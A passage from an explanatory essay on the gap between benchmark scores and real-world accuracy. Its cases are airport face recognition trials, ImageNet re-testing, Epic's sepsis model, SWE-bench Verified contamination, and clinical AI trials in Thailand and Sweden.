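The estimate is too high for the longest list, probably because the verification rate falls faster as the threshold gets stricter. It fell only six points between false accept rates of one in 10 and one in 100. For a list like Palm Beach's, though, two verification scores and the length of the list were enough to predict a result near 70% without an airport trial.

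### The airport's share

The other 22 points cover the site, the cameras, the gallery photographs, the people and the software version. Each part accounts for about half of the gap in percentage points, but their relative size depends on the measure. The change of task increased misses by a larger factor, tripling them from 10 to 31 in every hundred, before the airport raised them to 53. The airport removed a larger share of the remaining successes, about a third, compared with about a quarter for the change of task.

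Other differences between the two tests make this split uncertain. The 69% is the score of the best of eight products, which may not have been the one from Identix, Visionics's successor, and the Palm Beach system may have run older software. The benchmark allowed false alarms on 1% of unlisted people, while Palm Beach had them on 0.4% of face captures, or at most 0.8% of people. A limit of 0.4% would have lowered the benchmark score by three or four points, so the airport's share may be nearer 18 points than 22. On the other hand, the benchmark scored single pictures, while each employee who walked past the Palm Beach cameras could give the system several chances.

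The largest uncertainty comes from having only 15 employees, which could make the standard error of the 47% as large as 13 points. If the group had scored 60%, the estimate of the task's share of the gap would have been 70%, and if it had scored 34%, the estimate would have been 38%.

The other trials give similar results. At Logan the detection rate was 61%, 29 points below the benchmark. Kiosk Marketplace reported that the airport had scanned photographs of 40 employees into the database. If the list held only those 40, the best system of 2002 would have scored about 75% on it, so the task explains half of the gap. If the list held several hundred people, the task explains nearly three quarters.

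Mainz used a stricter threshold than the benchmark, with false alarms on 0.1% of passers-by. With a list of 200 people, this requires an f of one in 200,000. At that f, the best system of 2002 would have scored about 58% on visa photographs, which is a fairer comparison for Mainz than the 70% that system would have scored at a false alarm rate of 1%. The police summary on the website of the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN) put the achievable rate at over 60%, so in good conditions the station matched the benchmark, although with software four years newer. Bad conditions brought the average down to about 30%.

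### Rare targets and longer lists

A higher detection rate would not have solved Palm Beach's problem with false alarms. A false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 captures a day gives about 40 false alarms a day, close to the county's own count of 1,081 over the 26 days of the first phase, or 42 a day.

Nobody knows how many people on the list pass the checkpoint each month. If one did, the system would raise an average of about 1,220 false alarms a month and, at a detection rate of 47%, 0.47 correct ones. About one alarm in 2,600 would be correct, compared with 69% of alarms during the trial.

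Statisticians call the share of alarms that are correct the precision:

precision = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

Here p is the base rate (the share of passers-by who are on the list), d is the detection rate, and a is the share of unlisted people who set off a false alarm. At Palm Beach, p would be one in 152,000, d is 0.47 and a is at most 0.008. When p is this small, precision depends mainly on p and a. If the system had reached the benchmark's 90% detection rate at the checkpoint, about one alarm in 1,350 would have been correct. If detection had stayed at 47% but the false alarm rate had been a tenth as high, one alarm in 260 would have been correct.

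The Met's false alert rate in 2026 was far lower, at about one in 270,000 faces with a list of at least 17,000 photographs. But a system with that rate that detected 89% of listed people would still be wrong in about two of every five alarms at a checkpoint as busy as Palm Beach's, if only one listed person came through each month. More than 99% of the Met's alerts are correct partly because its vans go where many wanted people walk past.

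False alarms also increase with the length of the list. Steinhardt, according to the ACLU, warned that the two to three an hour at Palm Beach could become debilitating if the airport screened all its passengers, since errors would presumably grow as it added photographs. The two changes multiply each other:

false alarms a day = captures a day × N × f

At Palm Beach, f is about one in 62,000. At the same threshold, a list of 3,000 photographs would have produced up to 480 false alarms a day, or one every two minutes over 16 hours. Four such checkpoints would have produced up to 1,920. These are upper limits, because an unlisted person who resembles two people on the list sets off only one alarm. The airport could have raised the threshold to keep false alarms at 40 a day, but the benchmark results suggest that the longer list would then have lowered the detection rate by about 13 percentage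 points. Steinhardt was therefore right that expanding the system would make it worse, through either more false alarms or more misses.

NIST now writes the false alarm rate as FPIR(N, T), the false positive identification rate for N enrolled people at threshold T. The rate depends on both N and T, so a supplier's quoted rate is incomplete without the number of people enrolled.

### Capture, match and operator

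A watch-list system catches somebody only if three things happen in turn. The camera must capture a usable picture, the software must match it, and the operator must accept the alarm. If c, m and o are the shares of listed people who get through each stage, then

share of listed people caught = c × m × o

Three stages that each succeed 90% of the time together catch only 73% of people. Palm Beach's 47% covers the first two stages, because the county counted alarms and not the guards' decisions. If the software matched usable pictures at the benchmark's rate of 69%, about 68% of walks must have produced a usable picture, meaning one as good as a visa photograph. This is an approximation because the stages overlap. The Palm Beach County Department of Airports found that head movement and weak light affected both capture and matching.

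The system's 2,374 correct alarms come to about 2.5 for each of the 958 attempts. If they had fallen at random, only about 8% of the attempts would have produced none, but 53% did. The system tended either to recognise somebody several times on one walk or to miss them altogether. Some correct alarms may have come from employees on walks that nobody logged, but these would have to make up most of the total to explain this pattern. The usual cause of a miss was therefore probably something that lasted for the whole walk, such as glasses, a lowered head or a poor photograph in the gallery, rather than a single bad frame.

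Extra pictures helped much more with visa photographs. Grother found that combining the scores from five pictures of each person halved the verification errors, and so did combining two leading systems. With more pictures and three systems together, the verification rate reached 99.7%. Errors that differ from picture to picture tend to cancel out when the software combines several pictures. Repeated pictures of the same walk at Palm Beach did not have that effect.

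The operator can only lower the detection rate. If a guard wrongly cleared one correct alarm in ten, a 47% detection rate would fall to 42%. If one wanted person had passed through Palm Beach each month, a guard would have seen a correct alarm about once every two months, after some 2,600 false ones, and would have had good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. The published figures from Palm Beach and Logan do not include correct alarms that guards dismissed, so o remains unknown.

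Matching has since improved more than anything else. In a 2021 test that simulated passengers boarding international flights, NIST found that several algorithms identified travellers from a single scan with 99.5% accuracy or better. If capture still worked only 68% of the time, a nearly perfect matcher would raise Palm Beach's 47% to at most 68%. Today's software would do better, because it can also use pictures that the 2002 software could not.

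### What the earlier tests had warned of

*Evaluation Report* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001) describes the 2000 vendor test in full, including a small live trial that came closer to airport conditions than most of the experiments on stored images. Three people tried to get each system to recognise them within ten seconds. In one round, the vendors loaded 165 photographs from an ordinary staff-badge camera, including one of each subject, and the subjects walked towards the system's camera. In the second, the vendors took their own pictures of the subjects in the test room, and the subjects stood still. The table counts correct matches by the two systems that did best in the second round.

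| System and task | Old badge photographs | Pictures taken on site |
|---|---|---|
| Lau, verification | 0 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Lau, identification | 0 of 36 | 33 of 36 |
| Visionics, verification | 17 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Visionics, identification | about 10 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Visionics's 17 of 36 is 47%, the same as the later result at Palm Beach. With only three subjects the exact agreement is luck, but the fall from 94% to 47% was a serious warning about gallery photographs. The organisers had not expected so large a difference. They ruled out walking as the cause because the systems did better as people came closer, and they advised users to take gallery photographs with the system itself, where it is installed. They overlooked the head movement of people walking, which the Palm Beach testers later blamed for many errors. Their advice is sound for a staff entrance, but the police can't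 photograph fugitives at the airport in advance.

The next table compares problems that arose in the field trials, or would have arisen with real fugitives, with the results of the two vendor tests. Only the 2000 results were public when the airports began their trials.

| Problem | 2000 test | 2002 test | Did the 2000 test warn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Worst of the lighting conditions | 54% outdoors, 95% indoors | Yes |
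| Distance from the camera | Scores fell from two to five metres | Little change between 40 and 100 pixels from eye to eye | Yes |
| Old photographs | Best score 55% after about a year | About five points lost per year | Yes |
| Poor gallery photographs | Far fewer matches from badge photographs | All visa photographs of good quality | Yes, in the live trial |
| Head turned to the side | Stable below 25 degrees | 15% to 42% at 45 degrees | It underestimated the problem |
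| Head tilted up or down | No experiment on stored images | 40% to 53% at 30 degrees | No |
| Weak or uneven indoor light | Moderate light from behind the subject usually made little difference | Leading systems unaffected by a change of lamps | No |
| Glasses | No separate experiment | No separate experiment | No |
| Head movement | Walkers on video, movement not separated from distance | Close-up video of people talking | Only in part |

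The 2002 figures for turned and tilted heads are identification rates for the three leading systems with only 87 people in the gallery.

The 2000 test was most misleading about pose. It had called performance stable for head turns below 25 degrees, but Palm Beach found substantial losses at 15 to 30 degrees. The stable result came from older pictures, for which the organisers reported only the best score of any vendor, so it could hide a weak product. The only pose experiment with a result for each vendor used faces turned 45 degrees outdoors, so a buyer could not look up how Visionics's software performed at 20 degrees. The live trial then seemed to confirm the mistaken claim of stability. Blackburn and colleagues found very little difference between when subjects looked straight at the camera and when they let their gaze wander between targets around it, which turned their faces by 17 to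 24 degrees at first. But the angle changed as the subjects moved, and the trial had only three subjects.

The organisers left out tilted heads because they considered people looking sideways more common and important. This was reasonable for a camera at eye level, but a camera near the ceiling records almost every face from above.

The live trial didn't show a problem with glasses either. One of its three subjects wore them, and Visionics's software verified him from his badge photograph 7 times out of 12, as often as the man without glasses and more often than the woman without them. Testing one wearer in steady light could not have shown how glare affects verification at a checkpoint.

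Some of the clearest warnings concerned problems that the Palm Beach pilot mostly avoided. The employees' photographs were recent, so ageing can hardly have affected the 47% rate, though it would have lowered the rate for real fugitives. The vendors had noticed several gaps in the 2000 test, and their suggestions for the next one included light from the side and from below, impostors, several people in view at once, and testing each product for its intended use.

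### Whether the ranking of suppliers held

A benchmark could fail to predict a detection rate and still help a buyer choose the better product. In the 2002 test, Identix, which had absorbed Visionics, confirmed 90% of genuine identity claims and Viisage about 65%. Fresno's switch from Viisage to Visionics suggests the same ranking, though no data on it was published.

Logan tested both systems at the same time, and either one could have done better given the combined detection rate of 61%. If each system handled half of the passes, Visionics could have detected 74% and Viisage 49%, which would match Visionics's 25-point lead in the benchmark. But if Visionics repeated its 47% from Palm Beach, Viisage must have detected about 76%. Even separate results would have been hard to interpret, because one system's camera was in a kiosk and the other filmed people as they passed through metal detectors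 (Kiosk Marketplace, 2002).

The vendor tests suggest that the vendors' ranking depended on the conditions. On visa photographs in 2002, Cognitec and Identix tied for first place, with Eyematic three points behind. On faces turned to the side, Eyematic identified 42%, Identix 26% and Cognitec 15%. In the live trial of 2000, Visionics did better than Lau with old badge photographs, but Lau did better at identification once both had taken their own pictures. A buyer would have needed to know how the faces on the concourse would look and how good the watch-list photographs were to choose which ranking to use.

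A supplier's cameras can matter as much as its algorithm. The police at Mainz compared three complete systems, and according to EUCPN the clear winner had the best coordinated package of recognition software and cameras. Cognitec, which tied for first on the benchmark's visa photographs, supplied one of the three, but the summary identifies the systems only by number, so readers can't tell whether Cognitec's won.

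## Re-testing finished models on fresh data

The airport trials changed the camera, the light, the people and the task at once, so nobody could measure exactly how much each change reduced accuracy. Researchers who work with stored data can come closer by keeping the task the same and testing a finished model again on newly collected data.

### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of internet photographs sorted by the object they show. A model has to name the object in each test picture, and by 2019 researchers had measured their progress on the same test pictures for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 pictures by following the original procedure. They collected pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in about the same years as the originals, and again paid online workers to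 pick out the ones that showed a given object. They also made a new test set of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images.

Every model scored lower on the new pictures, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ImageNet results for six models. The last is a method from before neural networks became dominant in the field.

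| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Chance can't explain the fall, because with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by only about one point. A more serious suspicion was that developers had gradually fitted their models to the old test pictures, the danger that led face recognition testers to keep their pictures secret. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The straight lines that best fitted the scores, in percentage points, were

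ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

Each additional point on the old test corresponded to more than one additional point on the new one, so the better models generally lost less. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that this does not rule out tuning having caused an equal loss for every model.

The researchers' own explanation was that the new pictures were slightly harder. At least ten workers had judged each picture, so the researchers knew what share had picked it. They used these shares to choose three different test sets from the same pool.

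| Pictures chosen | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the shares in the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Those that workers picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three sets by hand, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between the sets. The accuracies of almost all the neural networks they tested, which came from several years of research, also spanned about 14 points. In a small experiment with CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old, so the new ones seem to have been harder only for the models.

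*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) argued that part of the drop in ImageNet scores came from the way Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets. A few workers can give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would pick a picture. If the new pool contains more doubtful pictures than the old set, some of them will get a high share by luck, and the matched set will be harder than it appears. The objection is sound, so the drop is a poor measure of how much worse the models do on ordinary new photographs. But it also supports the main finding, because this sorting error moved every model's score by several points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

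### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line formula works badly for weak models. It predicts about 19% for Fisher vectors, which scored 24%. Recht and colleagues got a better fit by first converting each accuracy with a function called the probit, written Φ⁻¹. It is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, and turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

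where u and v depend on the two datasets and are the same for all the models. A line through only the best and the worst model in the ImageNet table has u = 0.97 and v = −0.33. It predicts 66.5% for ResNet-152, 61.7% for VGG-19 and 43.1% for AlexNet, all within a point of what they scored.

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty, that each system has a skill s, and that the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty). If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

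accuracy = Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every system's accuracy without changing the ranking. This was presented as an illustration, not as a claim about how real pictures behave.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the relation holds. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations on several kinds of new data. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line. It was 0.996 for the new ImageNet pictures and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog added. For satellite photographs it was 0.984, although the models had learned from pictures taken between 2002 and 2013 and the researchers scored each model on pictures from 2016 to 2018, in the region where it did worst.

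The fit was much looser for wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at locations absent from the models' training data. R² was 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for the others. Of these tests, this one is the most like moving a surveillance system to another site, because the cameras differ in angle, lighting and background.

Miller and colleagues also found cases with no useful line. In one, models looked for tumours in slides of breast cancer tissue, and the new slides came from a hospital that stained and scanned its samples differently. Models that scored 95% on slides from the familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on slides from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A line also fitted poorly when random noise was added to the CIFAR-10 pictures, with an R² of 0.44. Giving the noise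 the same statistical structure as the pictures raised R² to 0.93.

Their mathematical analysis suggests a reason. They proved that, for a simple kind of classifier, the line appears when the new conditions weaken the signal or strengthen the noise in a way that doesn't depend on the particular models. It can disappear when the noise changes shape, or when an adversary who knows the models chooses the change, such as a fugitive who knows which poses defeat a particular face recognition system.

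*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that models that do better on familiar data can do worse on new data when the training data contains wrong labels and many irrelevant features. So even if accuracy on new data rises with accuracy on familiar data across several public datasets, it may not do so on the next one.

Finding the line normally requires correct labels for the new data, which operators in the field seldom have. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposed estimating the line from how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. Where accuracy follows a line, this agreement rate tends to follow nearly the same line. The method fails where accuracy does not follow a line, and an operator without labels may not notice.

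### The Epic sepsis model

Finished models are easier to re-test in hospitals than in airports, because hospital records eventually show which patients fell ill. Medical researchers use the term "external validation" for testing a finished model on patients from a place or time that its developers did not use.

The best-known example concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software is used by more than half of US hospitals, developed a model that calculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes. The company built it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals began using it.

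Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of 0.63 at their own hospital, based on 38,455 admissions in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 admissions, about one in eight of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%.

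The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 reflects a change in how sepsis was defined as well as a change of hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and dropped scores from after treatment had begun. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

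Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the researchers' set-up hypothetical and said that they had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before use. The threshold objection is weak, because the AUC covers all thresholds and a higher one would have missed even more than 67%. Epic also said that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a real benefit, but it amounts to one such patient for every 38 admissions flagged. The tuning objection was stronger, as later results showed.

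A second Michigan study, in 2024, found another reason the developer's figure was high. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, thought the records probably reflected doctors' suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that the software could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment. A test that includes later scores gives the model credit for diagnoses that doctors had already begun to make.

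Performance also varied between hospitals and over time. In a study of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of admissions, had the lowest values. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped when the pandemic changed the mix of patients, although there were fewer patients and the software was the same.

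Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the external tests of the first sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65, close to the original Michigan result. But the same review shows that outside tests can also match a developer's figure. Epic's index of patients at risk of sudden deterioration scored 0.79 in outside tests, against the company's 0.80. This may be because the events it predicts, intensive care and death, are much easier to identify in a record than sepsis. The company's end-of-life index fell from 0.89 to 0.76, but two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients, who are probably harder to tell apart than patients in general.

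Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system trains on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, about as high as or higher than the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

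At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so the alerts remained a burden. The threshold needed to catch 60% differed between hospitals, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could have missed many more patients than it expected. The results also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

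Doctors in that study saw the alerts, which may have influenced whom they treated and so whom the records counted as having sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the second version on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group without showing doctors its alerts. The same predictions had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis was used.

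The choice of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to rule out. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the definition used to train the model was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The first Michigan study covered only admitted patients, so comparing its AUC of 0.63 with the second version's 0.82 to 0.92 exaggerates the improvement. Wong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing both versions on the same patients, and the second version scored higher at every site.

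### Contamination and faulty scoring in SWE-bench Verified

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of public text, which may include the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it was hardly a problem for image classifiers.

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each task comes from a real fault report and its fix in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The grader then runs tests that the model has not seen to check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

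SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. After large early gains, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The company had found two faults in it, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

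The first was bad grading. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One failed any solution without a function of a particular name, although a correct repair did not need that function. Others checked for repairs to faults that the description left out. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

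Contamination raised scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each model reproduced some original repairs or task descriptions word for word, and Gemini did so from a task's reference number alone. The 31 tasks make up 6% of the benchmark, which is about as much as the best score had risen in six months. OpenAI did not measure how many points each model gained from memory, so the effect cannot be subtracted from the scores.

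OpenAI created the benchmark, which makes its criticism more credible. The research group Epoch AI has also labelled the test "Flawed", and had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors, well below the 16% that OpenAI's audit implies. Epoch AI reported in *SWE-bench Verified* that performance on the same tasks rose significantly when it improved the tools and raised the limits it gave the models in February 2026. A score on this benchmark thus measures a model and its set-up together, much as a score at Mainz measured the software together with its cameras.

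OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The company's probes found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. OpenAI also wants more tasks that experts write privately. Private tasks and better tests would still not show whether a passing repair is good enough to use. METR put that question to the projects' maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

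### Level and ranking

On new data, the ranking of models usually changes less than their scores do, but only when the models are clearly different. On ImageNet, models ten points apart kept their order. Among the top models, the first dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, although the two had the same new accuracy to a tenth of a point. A buyer can reasonably use a benchmark to discard weak products, but should give little weight to a lead of half a point.

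Ranking models also requires testing them on the same data. The second version of Epic's model scored higher than the first at all four hospitals, but its lowest score was 0.82 and the first version's highest was 0.84. Someone who compared only those two hospitals' reports would have picked the wrong version. Contamination also distorts rankings, because each company trains on its own collection of text. A model may lead by a few points because more of the test answers were in its training text.

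The cancer slides give the strongest reason not to trust a ranking in a new place. The models that scored 95% all looked equally good, and only slides from the new hospital could have shown which of them still worked there. Face recognition in 2002 was closer to this case than to ImageNet, because the ranking of the leading suppliers changed when faces were turned to the side.

Even where models keep the same order, a buyer can't tell from a benchmark score alone how accurate a product will be at a new site. The formula for the line has two unknowns, u and v, so testers need results from at least two models, and preferably more, on labelled data from the new site before they can use the line to predict how the others will do. For a street camera, they would record volunteers on site and run several products on the same video, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its 2022 recordings.

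## Trials in which people use the system

Re-testing a model on fresh data still measures only the model's performance. In use, a person has to give the system its input, read its output and decide how to act on it, and results can get worse at each step. The airport guards could only lower the detection rate, but a doctor or programmer can also correct a system's mistakes, so a person and a system together may do better or worse than either alone.

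A benchmark can't show whether an AI system helps the people who use it, because nobody uses the system during the test. Researchers usually find out through a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the system. The results of the people without it show what would have happened anyway.

### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if it is not found early. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year but had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had developed a deep-learning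 system that found signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

One earlier validation of such an algorithm used 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, so the patients came from the population it was meant to screen, but all the photographs were clear enough to grade.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses in eleven Thai clinics used the system on their patients. The researchers visited the clinics regularly over eight months, watched the nurses at work and interviewed them.

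The system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to refuse any picture below a set standard, so that the grades it gave would be accurate. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient whose picture failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected pictures, and were frustrated when the system rejected pictures in which they could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each picture before grading it, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

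The quality standard works much like the threshold in face recognition. A stricter standard makes the grades more accurate but leaves more patients without a grade. Suppose that a system rejects a fifth of all images and correctly grades 95% of the rest. Its accuracy in a laboratory test on gradable images would be 95%, but it would correctly grade only 76% of the images that nurses take.

Beede (2020) explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team had at first referred every patient with an ungradable image to an eye specialist. After watching the clinics, the researchers changed the procedure so that specialists first reviewed those images together with the patient's medical records. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip, although the algorithm was no better than before.

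The fieldwork accompanied a trial of the system's accuracy in clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without such disease. The researchers had excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed and people already diagnosed with severe disease, so the 91.4% applies to patients who are meant to be screened and whose eyes can be photographed.

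The laboratory's accuracy figure held up in the clinics, but the difficulties that Beede and colleagues described were also real. At Palm Beach, poor pictures caused misses that went unnoticed and lowered the detection rate. In Thailand, the system rejected pictures that fell below its quality standard, which protected the accuracy figure but shifted the burden to nurses and patients. A rejection is better than an unnoticed miss because the nurse learns of it at once and can act on it. But a health ministry that had looked only at accuracy would have planned for too few specialist appointments. The clinics referred 2,412 patients, nearly a third, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease.

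Google has continued with the system. Wang (2025), in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*, reported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide so far and announced about a million more in Thailand over ten years. That averages about 100,000 a year, enough to screen fewer than 2% of the country's six million diabetic adults. These totals measure how far the system has spread, but not how many patients received treatment in time because of it.

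### Breast screening in Sweden

In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), results in use confirmed what laboratory studies had suggested. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, or breast X-ray, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. Earlier studies had run AI software on stored mammograms. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the software in those studies was about as accurate as radiologists or better. When it ranked the examinations by risk, the top tenth contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

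These results suggested a way to save work. The software in the trial, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations get each score. In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. They first examined the images without the software's marks on suspicious spots, then with them. They were instructed to call back the women in the riskiest 1% for further tests, unless the alarm was obviously false. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

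After each X-ray, the hospital's image archive assigned the examination to a group at random. The radiologists knew which group it was in, but the women and the staff who took the X-rays did not. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the final results, covering the cancers that screening had missed.

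| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are the misses, M, a number that police forces with street cameras never learn. Sensitivity is the medical name for the detection rate, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The detection rate, C ÷ (C + M), is therefore 338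 ÷ 420, or 80.5%, with AI and 262 ÷ 355, or 73.8%, without it.

The 44% cut in readings could be predicted almost entirely by arithmetic. If two radiologists read a tenth of the examinations and one reads the rest, each woman needs 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, a saving of 45%. Researchers could have calculated this from stored images, provided that the scores of Swedish women were distributed as the makers expected.

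Tests on stored images could not measure how the system would change radiologists' behavior. A radiologist reading alone might look less carefully after seeing a low score and miss cancers, and one who saw a highlighted spot might call back too many healthy women. Neither happened to any harmful extent, as the women in the AI group had no more interval cancers than the others and the false positive rates of the two groups were practically equal.

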